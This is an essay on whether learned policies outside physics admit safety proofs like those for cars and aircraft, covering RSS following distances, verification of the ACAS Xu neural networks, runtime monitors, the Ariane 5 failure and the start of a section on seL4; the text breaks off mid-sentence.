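# Whether learned policies in software and social settings have structure comparable to physics for safety proofs

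## What physics gives to a proof of safety

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a machine will stay out of harmful states under every condition the argument covers. Engineers write such proofs for aircraft, cars and robots, based on facts about the physical world: energy is conserved, a car cannot change speed faster than its tyres allow, and objects move smoothly from one place to the next. Each of these facts is a structural prior, meaning something people accept about the environment or the controller before testing, which limits what can happen even in situations nobody has tested.

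A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training, such as a neural network that steers an aircraft, a trading program fitted to past prices, or a language model that edits files and sends messages. The aircraft flies through air that obeys known equations, but the trading program and the language model work in open-ended domains, such as a market or the internet, where nobody can list all the possible states, actions and participants in advance. It is unclear whether anything limits what can happen in those domains the way conservation of energy and limits on acceleration do in physical systems. If nothing does, a proof about a language-model agent may be only as reliable as an unchecked description of the world.

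### Where testing stops

The obvious alternative to a proof is extensive testing. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how people who monitor drug safety use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has suffered. If none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the true rate could still be one in a thousand.

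By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the risk of a fatal accident at about 10⁻⁶ per hour of human driving and suggests that society would want 10⁻⁹ from a machine. It estimates that showing this would take a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and the 3/n rule triples both figures. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and were offering their own approach, but the arithmetic does not depend on that. Ten thousand cars driving day and night would take about 34 years to log three billion hours. Miles on empty roads would count for little, and any change to the planning software would restart the count, since nobody could rule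 out that it had introduced a new fault.

The problem predates self-driving cars. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing, and that models of how reliability grows during debugging do not remove that requirement.

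### Proving and validating

A proof covers infinitely many situations at once. It needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the environment, and a specification, a formal statement of which outcomes count as safe. A procedure called a verifier then checks that the policy meets the specification relative to the world model. The Guaranteed Safe AI research proposal uses these terms, but the division is ordinary in engineering. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineers' association IEEE, describes it as requirements, models and tools.

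Let x be the state of the world, u the policy's action, and w everything outside the policy's control, such as gusts, sensor noise and other people. The world model gives the next state as F(x, u, w) and defines a set W of disturbances that can occur. The specification is a set S of safe states. The verifier has to show that a system which starts in an agreed part of S stays in S for every w in W, which no amount of sampling can establish.

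The proof in this exercise does not show that F and W describe the real road. Evidence for that has to come from validation. Leahy and colleagues point out that for many complex systems, formal verification applies only to a model of the system, and that designers cannot model unknown aspects of the environment. A proven system can therefore still do harm. Its world model may be wrong, for example if it leaves out ice on the road. Its specification may omit the harm, for example if it forbids collisions but permits stopping on a railway crossing. Or a software fault may make the car depart from the proven design. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues class hardware and software faults under "functional safety" and use "nominal safety" for whether the driving decisions are sound when everything works.

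"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues against using even a very good simulator as the world model, because validating the simulator is as hard as validating the policy. The argument applies well beyond cars. Suppose engineers run a policy π in a simulator and on real roads, and the two accident rates agree to within 10⁻⁹. They then replace π with a new policy π′, which with probability 10⁻⁸ makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may well not model that confusion, since π never provoked it, so its accuracy with π is no evidence about π′.

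Physics avoids this problem because the evidence for it is independent of the policy. Centuries of experiments on other objects support Newtonian mechanics at road speeds, and none of them depended on a car's software. A structural prior is valuable to the extent that it has this independence.

### How physical facts enter a proof

A conserved quantity limits which states a system can reach. If E(x) stays constant along every possible motion, a system that starts at x₀ can only visit states with E(x) = E(x₀), so a proof can rule out all other states without testing them. For example, suppose a car rolls from a standstill, with its engine off, down a drop of 20 metres. Without friction, ½v² + gh stays constant, where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is height. The car therefore cannot exceed √(2 × 9.8 × 20), or about 20 m/s, however the policy steers. Friction only lowers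 this limit. An engine with maximum power P can add energy no faster than P, so the car's total energy E satisfies E(t) ≤ E(0) + Pt, a looser bound that is still useful over a limited time.

Bounded acceleration limits how far an object can stray from its predicted position between checks. If a car's acceleration never exceeds A in magnitude, then after a time t its position differs by at most ½At² from where constant velocity would have taken it. With A at 10 m/s² and a check every tenth of a second, the difference is at most 5 centimetres. With a check every second, it is at most 5 metres. A proof of safety can therefore cover the moments between a computer's samples, although the guarantee weakens quickly as the interval grows because the bound increases with the square of the interval.

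Smoothness lets a single test prove that nearby situations are safe too. This requires a Lipschitz bound, which is a constant L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y in some region, where f(x) is the safety margin in situation x. If a test at x finds a positive margin m, every situation in the region closer to x than m/L also has a positive margin. For example, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² from speed v needs v²/8 metres to stop, and below 32 m/s that distance grows by at most 8 metres for each extra metre per second. If the car stops from 30 m/s with 8 metres to spare, it will also stop in time from any speed below 31 m/s. Enough overlapping tests can prove safety over a whole range of conditions, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

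A barrier function is the most ambitious of these tools, since it turns a condition on the present moment into safety for all later time. It is a function h(x) that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller has to choose actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is some fixed positive number. So h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and a quantity above that curve never turns negative if it began positive. Safety has become an invariant, a property that stays true after every allowed step once it is true at all.

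The difficulty is finding an h for which the controller always has a suitable action. For a car approaching a stationary lorry, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, h = gap − v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed and b is the braking it can count on. Under full braking, this h stays constant because each metre travelled reduces both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by one metre. The gap alone would not work, because at 30 m/s and ten metres from the lorry it is still positive even though a crash is unavoidable.

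### A worked case: the following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies this kind of reasoning to traffic. Tort law requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this duty of care into five rules that can be expressed mathematically, the first of which is not to hit the car in front.

Let the rear car travel at speed v and the front car at speed w. The front car suddenly brakes, at a rate of at most B. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it might even be accelerating, at a rate of at most a. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

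d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the expression comes out negative. With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, and rates of 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B, the gap is about 79 metres.

| Term | Metres | What physics supplies | What someone has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| vρ | 15.0 | distance is speed times time | the car responds within 0.5 s |
| ½aρ² | 0.25 | effect of constant acceleration | it accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² meanwhile |
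| (v + aρ)²/(2b) | 120.1 | braking has to remove the energy of motion | tyres, brakes and road deliver at least 4 m/s² |
| w²/(2B) | −56.25 | the same, for the front car | the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² |

Comparing the two stopping points is enough as long as the rear car brakes more gently than the front car might (b < B). Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, goes through the possible patterns of relative speed and finds that, under this condition, the gap is smallest either at the outset or when the rear car has come to rest, so checking those two moments covers all the others.

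Induction extends the proof from one braking manoeuvre to a whole journey. The gap is safe at the start. If it shrinks to the threshold d, the rear car makes the prescribed response, and the formula guarantees that the rear car will not hit the front car before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Then the argument repeats. The threshold plays nearly the same role as a barrier function, except that the gap may dip below d during the response, because d already includes the distance lost then. Each pair of cars gets its own calculation and the car follows the strictest resulting limit, so heavy traffic does not make the proof harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) extends the formal verification, with separate theorems for cars that travel in the same direction and cars that approach each other in one lane.

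None of this requires knowing how the driving policy works. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the usual arrangement. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, drives the car while a small decision module monitors the RSS condition. The module switches to a simple braking controller when the condition fails, and switches back once the condition holds with some margin. The theorem concerns only the simple controller and the switch, so it applies to any learned policy that cannot prevent the switch from acting.

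Physics gives the form of each term but not its value, and even the values for the car's own brakes are less certain than they look. The available braking force depends on friction. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists the factors that affect friction: tyre tread and temperature, wet or overheated brakes, the slope and camber of the road, and how much grip the car is already using to turn. Braking depends on the road under each tyre during the stop, which may differ greatly from the average over the last kilometre. In the paper's calculations for two cars at 25 m/s, the required gap ranges from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has superb brakes and the front car has poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car grips well. A car designed for the worst case on every road would leave gaps too large to be practical.

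In work that Intel funded and one Intel employee co-wrote, they propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, proving safety within each, and treating the choice of region probabilistically. The theorem stays exact, and the whole validation problem becomes whether the car's estimate of its region is correct. That seems more honest than hiding the uncertainty in a "worst case" that holds only most of the time.

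### The assumption about the other driver

The last line of the table, the limit B on the front car's braking, is an assumption rather than a law of mechanics. With good enough tyres, the front car could brake at 12 m/s², which would raise the safe gap to about 98 metres, and a car following at 79 metres might hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than B, the inductive proof fails and there might be an accident. The rear car cannot know how hard the front car can actually brake. Setting B to infinity would avoid the problem by treating every car ahead as already stationary, but it would require a gap of 135 metres in the example and, in their view, prevent any normal flow of traffic. They conclude that regulators should set the value of B.

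This is a choice about the specification as well as the model. RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, because a careful driver boxed in by other cars may have no way to avoid one. Hasuo compares the assumptions about other drivers to a contract and sets aside the case where a comet stops the front car dead, since the car behind would not be to blame. That may be a sensible way to allocate liability, but the theorem gives passengers no guarantee against crashes that their car does not cause.

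IEEE 2846, published in 2022, standardises these assumptions. For a set of common traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider, each as a bound on some aspect of their motion. When one car follows another, the only required assumption is a maximum deceleration for the vehicle ahead. The bounds have to capture "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the overview slides of IEEE (2022) define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The slides leave the maximum as a symbol and cite German rules that let a system assume at most 10 m/s² (about 90 metres in the worked example). A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers ways to choose values. The standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, according to the working group's page (IEEE, *WG*), and does not guarantee the safety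 of the overall system.

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) took its value for B from drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen. Just under three hours of recordings yielded 328 cases of one car following another, and the hardest braking by any lead car was about 2.0 m/s². That figure is fine as a description of those three hours, but it is weak as a bound in a proof because, by the 3/n rule, 328 cases cannot exclude harder braking in up to one case in 110. For two cars at the campus limit of 50 km/h, with the other values as before, the required gap is zero if B is 2.0 and 23 metres if B is 8.

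The formula's answer of zero is itself wrong. The original proof assumes that b is less than B, which is no longer true once the rear car has the better brakes. The cars can then touch midway through braking even though their final stopping points are apart. Koopman and colleagues found this flaw in the formula and added a correction. In the campus example, the rear car would need a following distance of about 1.5 metres.

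A statistical threshold makes the choice more explicit but does not remove it. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) fits a curve to the hardest tenth of recorded braking events and counts as foreseeable whatever happens at least 0.1 times per hour. By that criterion, braking by the car ahead is foreseeable only up to an average deceleration of 2.34 m/s². The threshold of once in ten hours is 100 million times the rate allowed by a target of one death in a billion hours. The two rates are not directly comparable, because harder braking need not cause a death, but a gap that large leaves a great deal for other safeguards to handle.

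### Environments with other constraints

Driving is thus constrained both by mechanics and by what people tend to do. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a broader classification of environments, based on the laws that a world model has to respect. It distinguishes physical, digital, social and scientific environments and notes that real systems often belong to several at once.

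In a physical environment, the constraints are contact, collision, gravity, friction and the geometry of motion. These have known equations, so anyone can compare a predicted movement with a reference solution and see whether an object has passed through a wall. In a digital environment, the constraints come from the semantics of programs, including the calls an interface accepts, the states a screen can be in, the logic of a file system and the protocols of a network. Transitions between states are largely deterministic, but error codes, permission checks and edge cases create many branches. Anyone who can run the program can check a predicted transition against the actual result.

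The constraints of a social environment are beliefs, goals, norms and institutional rules. Chu and colleagues single out two features of these environments. The rules are normative, meaning that they concern what should happen as well as what will, and they are subject to reflexivity, meaning that people change their behaviour in response to a prediction or rule about them. Traffic is a plausible example. Drivers who learn that automated cars always leave 79 metres may start to pull into the gap, and relying on an assumption about their behaviour would then make the data behind it out of date. Physical and digital violations can be checked against a reference solution or a program run, but Chu and colleagues give no comparable check for social violations and remark only that they undermine coherence. Scientific environments, such as the weather or protein folding, have mechanisms that people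 must discover from data, and checking a prediction usually takes a laboratory or field measurement.

The classification is about what a predictive model should get right, but a proof of safety needs more than that, because it has to cover every transition and running a program checks only one. Digital environments look better suited to proof than physical ones in one respect. People wrote the rules, so F can in principle be exact, while no model of a wet road ever will be. They look worse in another respect, because changing a single character can turn a refusal into a permission, and where that happens no useful Lipschitz bound connects one tested case to its neighbours. Social environments seem less promising, although an institution can sometimes impose a limit that nature does not, such as when a regulator fixes the value of B.

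Four questions help distinguish a bound that can play the role of physics in a safety proof from one that only appears to. They apply to market rules and restricted software agents as well as to cars.

- What holds whatever the policy does? For the following distance, the relation between speed, braking force and stopping distance does. The front driver's restraint is a separate matter, and may itself depend on how the car behind drives.
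- Who can check it independently? Any test track can measure a car's brakes without the manufacturer's help. Nobody can inspect every vehicle that the car will ever follow.
- Over what horizon does it hold? The formula covers one stop and the induction covers the rest of the journey, for as long as the tyres, the road and the other drivers stay within the assumed numbers.
- What has broken it? Koopman and colleagues collected candidates for RSS, among them brakes that fade from heat, a boulder that stops the car ahead, a vehicle that slides backwards down an icy hill, and a road that lost its grip under a spilled cargo of slime eels.

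## A neural network that steers aircraft apart

A safe following distance between cars depends on mechanics and on a guess about how hard another driver will brake. A safety proof for two aircraft on converging courses can rely more on physics. Engineers trust the equations of flight, the sky contains few other obstacles, and the specification is short. The system must prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

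After a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing an onboard warning system, TCAS, which all large passenger aircraft must now carry. Its designers derived the rules from the geometry of flight paths. Its successor, ACAS X, is a family of systems whose rules come from numerical optimisation. ACAS Xa tells airline pilots to climb, descend or level off, and ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft to turn left or right.

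### From a table to 45 networks

The optimisation uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. As Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) explain in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, the probabilities describe how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. A near-collision carries a large penalty. An alert carries a small one, because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. Dynamic programming then gives every action a in every state s a score,

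Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate penalty (a negative number), P is the probability of reaching state s′, the sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The designers compute these scores in advance for a grid of states. In flight, the computer interpolates between the nearest grid points and issues the advisory with the best score.

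The ACAS Xu table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an experimental replacement made of 45 neural networks, which were trained to reproduce the table's scores and together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five possible advisories. The system issues the one with the best score, which is either "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right, weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

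Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,305 adjustable numbers. The full set has about 600,000, which is tiny compared with language models. The networks are still harder to check than the table in one respect, because each computes an answer for infinitely many possible inputs. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient to show that the networks had no faults.

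### Proofs about the networks alone

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs max(0, x), a function called a ReLU. If the sign of every sum is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of positive and negative units. It searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily letting units break the max(0, x) rule. It then repairs the broken units one at a time, and splits the problem into a positive and a negative case only when the same unit has needed repair five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the signs of the rest. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds everywhere in the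 region. The problem is NP-complete, so any method of this kind will probably fail on some networks.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. Two require that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, under specified conditions. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks concerned in about 11 hours of computing. A property about distant, slow intruders took 110 hours, and Reluplex proved it for 41 networks but reached no result for four. For another property, it found an input on which one network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

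One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring action when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. After seeing this result, the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks favour repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is distant. By that judgement, the fault lay in the specification.

The verifier uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding error raise confidence in its answers without guaranteeing that they are correct. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But even a larger or more exact verifier would prove only the properties it is given, and none of these ten refers to a collision.

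### Proofs about the flight

Jeannin and colleagues instead asked which advisories are safe given the positions and velocities of two aircraft, regardless of what system issues them. They studied the version for airliners, which uses a table to issue vertical advisories, and did not examine the neural networks.

Suppose an aircraft with vertical speed v receives an instruction to climb at speed u or faster, and the pilot accelerates upwards at a or more. The lowest path that complies with the advisory has height

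vt + ½at² until the climb reaches u, and ut − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

Every compliant path lies on or above this one, so an intruder that stays more than 100 feet below it or more than 500 feet to the side is safe no matter how hard the pilot climbs. For example, an aircraft in level flight that is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), and accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If an intruder at the same height approaches at 1,000 feet per second, the advisory is safe when the intruder is at least about 6,000 feet away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, that distance rises to about 11,000 feet.

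They then proved the general statement in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. In the model, the system may keep its advisory or switch to any other that passes the safe-region test, and the pilot may choose any acceleration that complies. This can repeat any number of times. Under these conditions, no near-collision occurs over any length of time, so the safe region works as an invariant. Speeds, accelerations and sizes are symbols in the theorem, so it also holds for new values and new versions of the table.

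The next comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the real table. With a three-second reaction time, 97.7% of the points were "safe or unresolvable", meaning that either the table's advisory passed the test or no advisory did. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, had a provably safe alternative that the table did not choose. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) separate the safe points from the unresolvable ones for the roughly 196 billion points where no advisory is yet in force. They count about 15 billion counterexamples there, and between 10 and 13 billion points with no provably safe advisory.

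In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the equipped aircraft climbs at 1,980 feet per minute. If both kept these rates, they would pass after 20 seconds with about 560 feet between them. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot complies and no later advisory corrects this, the vertical gap shrinks to about 30 feet. The developers had found the same behaviour in simulations and were already changing it.

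Many counterexamples are less serious because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. A second theorem therefore identifies points of no return, where the advisory may leave no later correction that is guaranteed to work. Both of the following counts assume that pilots take five seconds to react to the first advisory and follow a second one from the seventh second. There are 32 million such counterexamples if the pilot holds a steady vertical speed while reacting and then complies exactly. There are 899 million if the pilot may accelerate at half of gravity during the delay and may somewhat exceed the advised acceleration. Both counts use the same physics, so the 28-fold difference comes entirely from assumptions about the pilot.

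The comparison also does not check states between the grid points. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification, and their 2015 paper shows how interpolation can select an advisory in the middle of a cell that is not the best one at any of the cell's corners.

### The network and the aircraft together

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together, in a closed loop where each advisory changes the aircraft's course and the new position becomes the next input. Separate proofs about the networks or about safe regions each leave out one of these two parts.

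Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. Between two advisories one second apart, the idealised motion is linear and reversible, so a computer can calculate exactly which positions could have led to a given collision a second earlier. It keeps the positions where the network would have issued the advisory needed to produce that motion, and repeats the step until no predecessors remain or a path leads back to an intruder beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet. To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before feeding it to the network. The method only has to run the network on each rounded state, without analysing its layers, so it works for any architecture if the state has few enough variables.

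The assumptions favoured the system, since the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Even so, with the collisions divided into 1,267,200 groups, the search usually took less than a minute to find one that an intruder could reach from far away. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters without the rounding, the original networks also produced near-collisions.

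In one of these encounters, a slow aircraft receives a turn advisory as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the equipped aircraft is moving clear of its path until the network turns it back into danger. A third ends in a near-collision after 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers stand for the same direction, so the network's input has jumped even though the aircraft have moved smoothly. Bak and Tran regard this jump as the likely cause. Smooth motion therefore does not guarantee a smooth controller if the coordinates have a break in them.

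These results show why the earlier properties did not establish that the network keeps aircraft apart. One of them requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This property covers a single decision, but a long encounter contains more than a hundred, so a network can satisfy it and still turn too late for the aircraft's speed, choose the wrong side, or reverse the turn a second later.

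Random simulation was a poor substitute for the backward search. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights. The batches averaged 0.07 near-collisions each, so more than nine in ten would have contained none. By the 3/n rule, a batch with no near-collisions would have supported a failure rate below one in 500,000 without revealing the encounters described above. In all 150 million runs, no equipped aircraft involved in a near-collision flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a case at 964 feet per second.

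Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system is safe against every intruder in the model when the equipped aircraft flies within a narrower range of speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, and the proof covers only the version with rounded inputs. A manufacturer could fly that version, with slightly worse performance, and Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification. Their negative finding applies to an early prototype and not to every later member of the family.

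### How large a system the methods reach

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) connects a safety proof about flight to the verification of a neural network. It starts from a proven set of safe actions, much like the safe regions for ACAS X, and translates it into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. A network verifier proves that condition, and the theorem about the flight then extends to the network for unlimited time. In a standard benchmark for vertical collision avoidance, the method proved some scenarios safe and listed all the regions containing counterexamples in others. The ten properties in the Reluplex study, by contrast, were sensible expectations, but nobody had derived them from a proof that an aircraft meeting them would avoid a collision.

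Bak and Tran cite the 2021 results of VNN-COMP, an international competition for network verifiers, as evidence that methods which reason through a network's layers scale poorly to large, complex networks. Closed-loop proofs have a further difficulty because the number of regions to examine grows with every variable in the state. An earlier analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system needed 227 processor hours even with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran's method took about a minute for larger networks at the same speeds, but it had to assume ideal motion.

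A barrier function can avoid such an enumeration because one formula covers the whole state space, but someone has to find the formula. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) gave that task to language models. A model proposes a formula, a program tests it on 5,000 sample points, and a logical solver then tries to prove the required conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the counterexample and revises its formula. With Claude Sonnet 4, the method solved 90 of 100 systems with one to eight variables, while a single prompt to the same model solved 41. With the older GPT-4o, the method solved 46.

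The solver checks every proposal, so the proof does not depend on the language model's reliability. The difficulty of the systems does matter, and at least one of them is very easy. It has two variables that start with x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55. The unsafe region has x₁ between 0.45 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1. The model proposed x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, which is negative throughout the starting region and positive throughout the unsafe one. Each step shrinks the distance from the origin to a hundredth of its previous value, so the expression can never grow, and a few lines of arithmetic confirm the proof. The largest systems in the set have eight variables, the same number that Bak and Tran used to describe two aircraft, but the controllers in the published examples are short formulas rather than networks with thousands of weights.

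The equations of motion make proofs possible for learned controllers whose networks have a few hundred units and whose states have up to about eight variables. These systems are small, but collision avoidance is a useful task that fits within those limits.

### What the proofs take for granted

| | Katz and colleagues | Jeannin and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | networks, one decision at a time | vertical advisories, any number in sequence | rounded networks and aircraft in a loop |
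| Sensors | outside the proof | exact | exact |
| Response to advice | outside the proof | within a set delay, at a minimum acceleration | immediate and exact |
| Equipped aircraft | outside the proof | no turns, steady horizontal speed | constant speed, ideal turns |
| Intruder | outside the proof | constant velocity | constant velocity |

The assumption about the intruder is probably the most fragile. Jeannin and colleagues defend it by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But an intruder in a level turn with a bank of about 27 degrees accelerates sideways at half of gravity. After eight seconds it is 500 feet from its predicted position (½At²), which is the entire horizontal margin. Their model also excludes a second intruder and an intruder that reacts to advice from its own collision-avoidance system. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance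 Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) object that such severe restrictions on the intruder make the earlier guarantees less useful in real encounters, and their own proofs address manoeuvring intruders.

Pilots do not always follow the collision avoidance system. In 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen after the system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller. A theorem that assumes pilots comply with the system does not cover this case.

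Still, the four questions have better answers here than in road traffic. Whatever the network advises, positions change continuously and the airframe limits acceleration. Anyone with a radar can check this without the developer's help, and the theorem about safe advisories covers an unlimited time. The proofs have failed, or could fail, mostly because of what people do, such as when a pilot doesn't follow the advisory or the pilot of the other aircraft turns.

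### When reality leaves the model

The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight. Nobody can prove this in advance for every intruder, but an onboard computer can check it during an encounter. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, derives such checks from the model used in the proof. It produces a formula over two successive measurements that is true only if some behaviour of the model leads from the first to the second. Here, the formula would compare the intruder's current velocity with its velocity a second ago. Any difference beyond the allowed measurement error would mean that the theorem no longer applies to this encounter.

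A second check tests the controller's choices and can act before any harm occurs. It overrides an unsafe choice regardless of what produced it, like the decision module that monitors a car's following distance. Jeannin and colleagues suggest this arrangement for ACAS X, where the final advisory from the table would pass through the safe-region test. They note that it would give strong guarantees whenever the model's assumptions hold, but would require an extra component in the aircraft.

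The two checks provide different guarantees. The computer can replace a bad proposal from the network before acting on it, which preserves the proof, but the monitor detects a turn by the intruder only after it has happened. ModelPlex can allow for deviations up to a bound chosen in advance by requiring that the next state would remain safe even with a disturbance of that size. Outside that bound, the alarm is correct, but the original safety theorem doesn't cover what to do next. Leahy and colleagues make the same point about a car whose monitor finds that the brakes have weakened. The monitor cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid difficult roads or stop, and someone has to verify whichever fallback the designers choose.

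Fulton and Platzer proposed one answer in 2018, called justified speculative control. While observations fit the model, a learning controller may choose only from actions that the proof permits. Once they stop fitting, that restriction is no longer justified, so the controller may try other actions. It can also receive a reward for bringing the system back towards states where the model holds. This is reasonable in an unmodelled situation, but the safety theorem does not apply until the model holds again. To keep a guarantee, the designers would need a second proof with weaker assumptions, such as an intruder that may turn at any rate its airframe can withstand. That proof would require larger distances between the aircraft, which may already be too close.

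### A physical limit from another rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket left its planned path about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. The software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the conversion failed because the number was larger than 32,767, the maximum such an integer can hold.

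The programmers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail and protected four of them, leaving the other three unprotected partly to limit the load on the processor. According to the board, they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different early trajectory and built up horizontal velocity much faster, so one of the unprotected variables exceeded a limit that it could not have reached on the older rocket.

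The software did detect the error. It was designed to respond by shutting down the affected unit and relying on the backup. That made sense for a random hardware fault, but the backup ran the same program and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

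The bound on the variable depended on a particular trajectory as well as the laws of mechanics. Those laws still held, but the bound stopped being valid when the trajectory changed. Comparing it with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the problem, but the board found that the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory data out of the unit's requirements.

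## Verified operating systems, compilers and distributed programs

The conversion that destroyed the first Ariane 5 would succeed exactly when the value was from −32,768 to 32,767. Such conditions are exact when a programming language has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does to the computer's state. Software might therefore have stronger structure than physics.

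Proofs about programs consist largely of Hoare triples, written {P} C {Q}. If condition P holds before the instructions C run, condition Q holds afterwards. For a 16-bit integer x, the triple

{x = k and k < 32,767} x := x + 1 {x = k + 1}

is true, but it becomes false without the limit on k. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so a proof can run to hundreds of thousands of lines without anyone checking them by eye. With such a tool, the Ariane engineers would have had to prove that the velocity figure stayed in range, which the semantics alone could not have told them.

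### The seL4 kernel, level by level

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware and keeps other programs out of each other's memory. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code does only what a much simpler abstract specification allows. Computer scientists call this relation refinement. To prove it, they defined a relation R between states of the specification and states of the code, and showed that

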